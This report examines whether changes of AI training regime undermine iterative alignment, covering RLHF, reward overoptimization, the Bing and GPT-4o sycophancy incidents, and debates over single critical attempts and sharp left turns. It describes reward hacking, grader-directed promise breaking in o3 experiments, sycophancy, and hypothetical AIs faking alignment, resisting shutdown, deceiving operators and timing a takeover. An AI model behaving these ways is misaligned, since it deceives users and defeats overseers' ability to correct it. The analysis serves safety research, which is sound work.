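# Do Changes of AI Training Regime Help or Hurt Iterative Alignment?

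## Training regimes, discontinuities and what iteration requires

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In most of this work, developers train a model, look for ways it misbehaves, fix what they find and apply the lessons to the next model. This process, called iterative alignment, relies on the next model being similar enough to the last for those lessons to apply. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, risk losing that similarity whenever they start training in a new way.

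A training regime is the kind of data, objective and feedback that a developer uses to train a model. A regime change is a switch to a new regime, or a large shift of effort towards one. Developers first trained language models to predict text, then trained them on human ratings, then on tasks that a program can check, and most recently on long autonomous tasks. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such changes make iteration easier or harder. Some think they make it easier because developers choose the changes and can prepare for them, while others think they make it harder because competition leaves little time to prepare.

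### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer has a neural network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so the resulting base model has plenty of skill but no settled character. It will continue a physics lecture as a physicist would and a swindler's letter as a swindler would.

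In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a memo to colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) argued that purely predictive training should produce a predictor and not an agent with its own aims. He put the chance of a catastrophic problem from pretraining alone at 1–5%. A commenter on the essay replied that a sufficiently good predictor would come to care about many things besides the prediction it is making.

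Everything after pretraining is post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then moves to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The source of the scores depends on the training regime.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Asking people about every answer would be too slow, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the language model to score well with it. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) describes this as teaching taste against a learned judge. The answers rewarded are those people would probably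 prefer, which are mostly better answers, but flattery and confident error can earn the same score.

RL on checkable tasks replaces the learned judge with a program that checks, for example, whether the model's answer is correct or its code passes all the tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats RLHF as a way to make models helpful and safe, and RL on checkable tasks as a way to teach them new abilities, especially in reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models trained this way typically write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer. A program is harder to flatter than a person, but it rewards any output that passes its check, so a model can earn reward in ways the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Reward can also rise without the intended improvement even when the model is not being cunning. Verma reports a run in which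 the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Long-horizon training gives a model a goal that takes many steps over hours or days, with nobody supervising each step. Much of the reward may depend on the final outcome. Hubinger gives the example of training a model to run a business at a profit. Money, influence and staying in operation help with nearly any goal that takes months, so rewarding the outcome also rewards securing them. In early 2024 he gave this route a 20–25% chance of proving catastrophic, the highest of the three he considered. In late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training. He expects an agent with long-term goals to fake good behaviour to protect those goals. A commenter on his essay doubted this, arguing that hiding a goal uses capacity the network could use for the task, so training would tend to remove the mechanisms for hiding it.

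RL on a new reward changes a model's habits as well as its abilities, because it strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows this in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A key usually works, but occasionally the rule changes and a hammer becomes the better choice. When the rule changed 5% of the time, the pretrained models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after the key failed once and 56% after it failed twice, close to the 21% and 57% that ideal statistical reasoning gives. RL taught them to commit to the action with the highest reward instead of matching the odds, which closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the base models and the best possible policy. But where the models hardly ever tried the hammer, the same training kept rewarding the key, and the hammer's small probability shrank by a further quarter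 to a half. RL raised the models' reward but left them worse calibrated and less inclined to try unusual actions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that more RL made a real model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader (the automated process that scores outputs), which is closer to a change of motive. They took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capability-focused RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task in which finishing meant breaking an explicit promise. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned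 that the grader rewards completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The trend varied in strength between evaluations, and a released model would also have had safety training, so these numbers describe what capability training does when nothing counteracts it.

### Three sources of abrupt change

A discontinuity is a change in capability or behaviour larger than earlier systems gave reason to expect. A regime change can produce one, but so can a training run with no change of method, if the model unexpectedly develops a new ability or behaviour partway through. A developer can also cause one without further training by giving a finished model a web browser or permission to run code unattended, which lets the same weights do things they could not do before.

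Unexpected jumps in performance sometimes occur under an unchanged training method, but they are seldom large. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on them for *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe. They found that most jumps were under 50 percentage points on the task in question, and that only a few took a model from chance to above 90%. In both of the examples they describe, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately tricky reasoning test, training compute had grown by about a factor of ten or more. Some jumps also disappear when researchers give credit for partial success. Nearly all of this evidence compares finished models of different sizes. The o3 checkpoints provide rarer evidence from within a single run, and Højmark and colleagues saw gradual change across them.

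The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access and filters. Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and act, extends the system without changing the model's weights. Shah and colleagues observe that using a new scaffolding technique inside a company is "a deliberate choice". They worry more about outsiders discovering a technique that works through ordinary access, since every user could then gain abilities that no safety test had covered.

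The dispute about iteration concerns regime changes because developers choose them before seeing their effects and could choose to wait or go slower. In practice, the boundary is unclear. Long-horizon training needs tools, so the two tend to arrive together, and a new regime may produce unexpected effects partway through its first run that developers did not choose.

### Continuity in inputs and continuity in time

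Lessons from one AI system may stop carrying over to the next if the two differ too much. Shah and colleagues base their plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, research effort and data increase. They do not assume that capabilities improve smoothly over calendar time. Their plan can tolerate a jump if it does not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, if such surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if the gain stays within a narrow ability, since the model's other weaknesses will then limit what it can do.

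Shah and colleagues have fairly good evidence for ordinary scaling. One study they cite predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which is a wide margin. Another predicted the average over 17 tasks to within one point, from models that used a twentieth of the compute. The evidence for regime changes is thinner. They concede that a radically different training technique could be a discontinuous improvement on existing methods, though they consider this unlikely. They also note that many studies vary only the scale of a model, and that counting improvements in post-training might reveal larger jumps. This gap matters more now, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

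Whether progress looks smooth also depends on how it is measured. In the discussion under Hubinger's essay, one commenter called progress "a smooth exponential", meaning that the gap between each model and the next keeps growing. Another replied that the same curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and proposed measuring the gap by how often the new model's answers beat the old one's. By that measure, the gap between releases did not seem to be widening. Neither measure tests whether a fix that worked on one model still works on the next, which is what iteration requires.

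Even perfect continuity in inputs gives no protection against speed. Shah and colleagues set out a standard growth model that makes this plain. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $I$ the research effort that goes into improving it:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\beta$ captures how much harder new ideas become to find as $A$ rises, $\lambda$ captures how well extra effort pays, and $\theta$ is a constant. Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power $c$. Effort then grows with the software itself, $I = cA$, and the equation becomes

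$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every doubling of $A$ takes less time than the one before, shorter by a factor of $2^{\lambda-\beta}$.

Suppose for simplicity that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by one, and that the first doubling takes twelve months. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (six months, three months, six weeks), so the whole infinite series fits into two years. Suppose also that finding a failure, fixing it and checking the fix takes four months. Developers can complete this cycle three times during the first doubling, once during the second, and not at all within the third. Yet the same equation relates effort to progress throughout, and a plot of progress against effort would be a smooth curve with no jumps.

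Whether real research behaves this way is unsettled. The threshold is a ratio $\lambda/\beta$ of one. Computer chess, the best-documented case that Shah and colleagues cite, has an estimated ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, and estimates for several other fields are above one but not by a statistically significant amount. The model also leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas. Shah and colleagues still take the possibility seriously, and they propose using AI to speed up safety work too, so that the thinking behind each step of progress keeps pace. This should help with diagnosis and repair, but less with failures that appear only after weeks of use by many people. Hubinger also points out that someone has to align the AI that does the safety research.

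### The correction loop and four tests

The basic unit of iterative alignment is the correction loop, in which developers detect a failure, diagnose it, fix it and check the fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a loop in which the company paused internal access to a model after failures that its evaluations had missed, built new evaluations and monitoring, and restored limited access.

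Every step of iteration requires somebody who can tell good behaviour from bad, which Hubinger calls ground truth. Iteration can begin when a person can read the record of what a model did and judge it, but if the system is smarter than its overseers, the flaw may be too subtle for them to catch. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. In tests of two o3 checkpoints by Højmark and colleagues, the written reasoning discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts, while 39–42% ended in an action aimed at the grader.

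The check at the end of the loop can also mislead. A model that does what it predicts the grader will reward behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Retraining after a failure may teach the first kind of model only what graders reward in that setting, so it passes the test but keeps the disposition that caused the failure.

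Four tests show whether a regime change left room for correction:

1. Did anyone anticipate its failures? A general warning that something may go wrong is too little. The prediction has to be specific enough to build a test from.
2. Did developers phase it in, with small runs, narrow tasks or limited access first, and enough time between steps to learn from each?
3. Did they monitor it, in training and in use, by means that could reveal the failure in question?
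4. Did they correct the failures before the next regime change, and before any harm became irreversible?

The fourth requirement matters most. Foreseeing a failure doesn't always stop developers from releasing the model, and they can still repair a failure they missed if they act in time. The next regime change is the deadline, because it may make the repair obsolete before anyone knows whether it worked.

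### The dispute and the single-shot premise

Few authors state either side of the dispute as one complete argument, so this report reconstructs both. The optimistic side holds that regime changes suit iteration because developers choose them, so they can work out what a new reward will encourage, introduce it gradually and watch for problems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, although lessons from different training methods are "useful but not definitive".

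Pessimists argue that a company falls behind its rivals if it declines a training method that raises capability, so companies adopt such methods once they work, whether or not anyone understands their other effects on a model.

The single-shot premise, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pressed hardest, is a separate claim. It holds that developers must align the first AI able to overpower humanity on their first try. This would be a critical attempt, meaning that nobody could undo a failure and try again. Adrià, a commenter on Hubinger's essay, disagreed, writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Regime changes bear on the premise because developers can rehearse only on weaker AIs. If they also change the training method before the critical attempt, the AI they must align will differ from the earlier ones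 in how it was trained as well as in power.

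## Training on human ratings, 2017 to 2025: a slow change of regime

RLHF took more than five years to go from research method to mass product. It began with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily write a formula for, such as a backflip. They showed a person two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. A simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

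The same experiments produced an early failure of the method. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changes.

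Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and used the comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights). Raters preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The researchers considered a summariser's errors fairly harmless and easy to spot, but expected later systems to make errors that were harmful and hard to spot.

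In early 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended RLHF from summarising to a wide range of requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, working mostly from requests that OpenAI's customers had typed. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought models trained this way to the general public.

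RLHF also required little computation. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that would tempt developers to skip the safer method, and they found they could remove most of it. So companies had reason to use RLHF whether they wanted a better product or a better-behaved model. Later regime changes did not always have this advantage, and RLHF's smooth adoption is little evidence of what developers do when safety requires them to give something up.

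### From comparisons to a trained model

InstructGPT's developers began with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on good answers that about 40 contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt in another set, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings.

The reward model gives every answer a score $r$. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices through the formula

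$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A lead of two points raises this to 88%. No reward model could predict every choice, because the raters disagreed in about 27% of cases.

In the last step, the reinforcement learning itself, developers subtract from each score a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the full reward is

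$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \kappa \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, $\pi$ is the probability after training, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is $2.3\kappa$. The logarithm's average over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to preserve some variety in the answers and to keep them close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

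The penalty can't help if the raters reward the wrong thing. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused such hedging by telling the raters to reward humility.

### How far developers can push a learned reward

A reward model only approximates human preferences, so at some point a higher score stops meaning a better answer. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they trained a model to write summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually it gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

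Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans and called its scores the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked both scores. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

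$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how well the learned reward works at first, and $\beta$ how quickly it stops working. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the true reward is $\beta d$. Take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, chosen only for illustration:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
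| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.73 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

At a distance of 20.1, the model is no better than when training began, and beyond that it is worse. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watched only that number would think the run was successful.

The decline was fairly predictable. $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak for a reward model of a given size. A language model of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, although they compared only those two sizes. In their runs, the drift penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that other training settings might change this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct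 Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits training on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

Gao and colleagues also calculated how much fresh feedback should help. If developers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true reward ends up $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single reward model. In the example, going to a distance of 16 with one reward model gives a true reward of 0.73, while two rounds of 8 give 2.95. This is about as close as the literature comes to a formula for the value of iteration. It depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ staying the same from one round to the next, which Gao and colleagues assumed to simplify the calculation and did not test. A change of regime replaces the reward itself, so there is no particular reason to expect the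 old constants to hold.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean rule for how much, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. They expected their curves might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. Their experiment also treats the rater's choice as correct, so it can't detect a model that pleases raters in ways they would regret, which is roughly what went wrong with GPT-4o in 2025.

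### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in OpenAI chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting strange conversations. In one, the chatbot insisted that a film due in December 2022 had not come out yet because it was only February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). A longer exchange with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose reached that paper's front page. The chatbot told him that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Mollman, 2023). By 17 February, Microsoft was considering limits on the length of conversations (Prakash, 2023). It soon introduced caps and later relaxed them.

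The evidence of haste is suggestive but mostly second-hand. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving so fast with an unfinished version of GPT-4. An article reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, adds that some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch a few months earlier, and that this contributed to the rush. In the same article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that the company had held the model back to build "a safety harness" first, but that nobody could do all of the alignment in a laboratory.

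Nadella is right that some failures appear only in use, which is also the optimists' argument. But Microsoft already had some use to learn from. Mollman's article, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. A company that releases early to learn has to act on what it learns, and Microsoft seems to have gone from a small audience to a huge one while the problem remained.

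Bing is less clear evidence about RLHF. The public accounts don't establish how much training on human ratings the model had received, so the trouble may have come from too little of it. Capping the length of conversations also made the behaviour rarer without changing the model.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

The second failure came from the reward. OpenAI regularly retrained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one update that added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. The update also made other changes, including some to how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged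 impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) for some time, and the company's published rules for its models forbade it, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The automated tests of behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the results of the other tests and released the model.

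The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn them. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the training and the test share the same error, and a worse model gets a better result. A larger test would have had much the same problem. The testers' vague discomfort was better evidence than it seemed because it didn't come from those ratings.

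The release and its correction took only five days. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday 29 April that free users had the old model back and that paying users would get it later that day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

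Going back to an old model removes a failure without repairing the training that caused it. OpenAI promised to make that repair by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results were favourable.

### Did the slow change leave room for correction?

Researchers anticipated the central failure of RLHF well. They had seen learned rewards go wrong in 2017 and 2020, and by 2022 they had a formula for how quality declines as a model is optimized too far against them. Sycophancy was also specific enough to test for. OpenAI had not made such a test part of its release process, so the researchers' foresight did not reach the people deciding whether to release the model.

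The phasing in was also good until late in the story. The method went from simulated robots to one narrow language task and then to paying customers, and the researchers had time to learn from each step. They learned in 2017 to keep collecting feedback, and in 2020 to supervise their raters more closely, after raters in earlier work had approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor. But this was the pace of research on a method that did not yet make much money, and nobody had set it as a safety measure. After ChatGPT the method did make much money, and Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot within about three months. That favours the pessimists, at least on whether developers will go slowly when they have a reason not to.

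Monitoring caught problems mainly after release. Users found the problems with both Bing and GPT-4o because the failures were visible in ordinary conversation. A model that behaved badly only when nobody was reading its output would have passed the same pre-release tests and drawn no complaints.

Developers corrected both products in days or weeks, but they did not fix the underlying weakness before the next change of regime. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, trained with RL on checkable tasks, in September 2024, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seven months later. Developers add new regimes on top of old ones, so by then they had to deal with the flaws of both human ratings and automatic checks.

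Still, RLHF gives the optimistic case some support. With years between the first experiments and mass use, people found failures early, understood them and mostly contained them. But this support is limited, because these chatbots could do little except write text to people, who then had to act on it. Some users may have taken GPT-4o's bad advice in those five days, and restoring the old version did nothing for them, but the model had no way to prevent its replacement. Ouyang and colleagues accepted a similar limit in 2022. They defended working on current systems for the feedback it gave them, but conceded that it would not expose them to problems that arise only in superhuman systems.

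## The dispute over a single critical attempt, 2022 to early 2025

In June 2022, a few months after Ouyang and colleagues conceded this limit, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar one central to his argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, will kill everyone. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* gives dozens of reasons to expect this outcome. He restated the argument in 2026.

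### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. He compares this with the history of neural networks, in which most researchers spent decades passing signals between layers through a complicated function, the sigmoid, before they found that a very simple one, max(x, 0), works much better. Using the worse function did no lasting harm. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to align a dangerous AI to rely on methods about as good as the sigmoid, because researchers won't have had decades of failures to learn from.

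His argument has five steps:

1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone, and nobody could learn from that failure.
2. Developers therefore have to train and test their methods below that level, on systems too weak to do such harm.
3. The alignment they achieve there must hold the first time an AI operates above the level, where it has options it never had in training.
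4. Some of the worst failures will not appear in weaker systems, or will return after a fix that seemed to work.
5. A developer can't escape the problem by stopping at a weak, safe AI, because somebody else will build a stronger one.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn plenty from weak systems, but he doubts that they will learn enough. One of his examples is an AI that behaves well to fool its developers, which only a sufficiently clever AI will do. If this failure appears about as early as the average alignment problem, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive the people looking for them.

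Developers could try to provoke later failures early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they correctly predict the failures, reproduce them realistically, and find fixes that still work on a far more capable system. He is especially doubtful about simulating a chance to take over. He thinks an AI faces a real choice about overthrowing its developers only when it expects to win, and that training against a simulated version would produce shallow fixes that fail in a smarter system.

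Even perfectly safe practice would differ from the real task. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and nobody can afford to fail at a vast engineering project a thousand times, so developers have to train on cheaper tasks. Yudkowsky also thinks they have little time, because he estimates that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can.

The most speculative part of the essay is its account of how an AI would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the results into a microscopic factory. But his argument requires only that some route to irreversible defeat exists. It depends far more on the empirical claim that the worst failures stay hidden in weaker systems. Developers can collect at least some evidence about that claim before any critical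 attempt.

### What developers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers must get the critical attempt right. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected them to learn a lot from these. He thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before continuing.

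Christiano's distinction is important but doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had also allowed for learning from weak systems. They disagree about how much of what is learned from weak systems applies to stronger ones.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the idea of a critical attempt more closely in June 2024. He pointed out that a sip from a new bottle of water is in one sense a critical attempt, since a drinker who swallows deadly poison learns nothing from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. A failure doesn't become more likely because it would be final. People also sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. To show that AI is different, a pessimist has to explain why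 practice won't be similar enough. One possible reason is that AIs may actively hide their motives.

Carlsmith ties the critical attempt to a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until AIs have this advantage, people can rely on AIs being unable to take over. Once AIs have it, people have to rely on AIs choosing not to. He distinguishes four kinds:

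| Kind of advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and could coordinate to do it | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if several AIs sought power within a short time, even without coordinating | Hardest of the four to avoid, since preventing coordination is not enough |
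| Long-term correlation | Humans would lose control if several AIs sought power over a long time, even without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from gaining a unilateral advantage, and might succeed. He is less hopeful about preventing groups of AIs from gaining one together. The obvious defence against a superhuman hacker is a superhuman AI guarding the network, and as people come to depend on such AIs, the AIs together may hold more power than anyone who would oppose them. Tools that humans can verify might provide some of this defence, and monitoring how AIs communicate might stop them from coordinating. Even so, he thinks some group of AIs will probably gain a coordination advantage if development continues unabated.

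The two correlation cases differ only in how much time people have to react. If a second AI escapes its developers' control six months after the first, people may have fully dealt with the first by then, but they may not have if the gap is a few days. So whether humanity faces a critical attempt of this kind depends partly on how quickly people can complete a correction loop.

### How training regimes enter the argument

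Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith bases the argument on changes of training method, so the connection drawn here is a reconstruction. A critical attempt differs from the practice before it because the AI is more powerful, and perhaps also because developers trained it in a new way. Unlike the difference in power, the difference in training is one developers could avoid by keeping a regime whose failures they already know. If they change regimes anyway, they give up some of the similarity to earlier practice that made the moon landing possible.

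A training regime can also affect whether AIs fail together. Carlsmith's examples of correlated failure include a war that gives many AIs an opportunity at once, and one AI's revolt encouraging others to join. Models from rival companies could also fail together if the companies copy each other's regime, because the models may pick up the same flaw even if they never communicate.

The training regime may matter most for how patient an AI is. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over is a matter of degree, so there may be a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. Suppose four successive AIs would succeed with probabilities of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. If all are misaligned and each tries immediately, there is a 75% chance that the first three fail, giving people three failed attempts to study before the fourth. If each waits until it would probably win, people have no failed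 attempts to study. A model that earns its reward within a single answer has little opportunity to learn to wait, whereas long-horizon training rewards giving something up now for a result days later.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a more specific reason to think that practice on weak systems won't be enough. He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would begin to work in situations far outside anything it had trained on, but its alignment would not. He called this a "sharp left turn".

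He illustrates it with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system makes the turn. Its training not to believe that bad outcomes are unlikely still works, but its training to accept shutdown does not, and it begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

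Soares explains the difference by arguing that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because the same mistakes cause failure in all of them. He thinks nothing comparable pushes an AI towards the goals its developers intended. Worse, in his view, an AI needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal, so a more capable one has a reason to override training that taught it to accept shutdown.

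His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced hunger and sexual desire in them rather than an explicit wish for descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of starting to want as many descendants as possible.

Soares concedes that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee such difficulties and change their training. He also says that a sharp left turn does not require an AI to improve itself. But his prediction is hard to test, because he expects AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and he says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. Since he expects the same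 reassuring results from safe and unsafe systems, his theory can't give developers much guidance.

The sharp left turn is also a problem for the optimists' premise that developers choose abrupt changes, because it could come from a model learning to generalise partway through an ordinary training run.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learned is lost when they die. Only genes pass to the next generation, and genes change very slowly. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

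Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. This speedup could happen without a sudden improvement in the human brain, because people only had to stop losing what they had already learned.

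AI developers waste far less learning than that. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and each new model usually uses much more computation than the last, so reusing all the computation spent on older models would give only a modest gain. Pope says that to repeat evolution's leap, a developer would have to build a learner whose goals leave out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process supervising it, and let it run without intervention.

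Reasoning models, which arrived later, are quite different from an animal whose knowledge is lost when it dies. A reasoning model begins each problem with what earlier training taught it about human values, keeps what it learns in its weights, and can be trained on the reasoning itself. It may at first seem closer to the animal than earlier models were, because it can explore at length in its chain of thought before anything scores the result.

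Pope later put his disagreement with Soares in terms of probability. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems causes sharp left turns, and $H$ the fact that humans had one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(G|H)}{P(\text{not } G|H)} = \frac{P(H|G)}{P(H|\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Someone who initially gives $G$ a 20% chance puts the odds at 1 to 4. If the human leap would have been a hundred times less likely without $G$, the odds rise to 25 to 1, or about 96%. Pope thinks Soares reasons roughly this way. Pope himself thinks the way evolution works made the leap almost certain with or without $G$. If so, the first fraction on the right is close to one, and the probability stays at about 20%.

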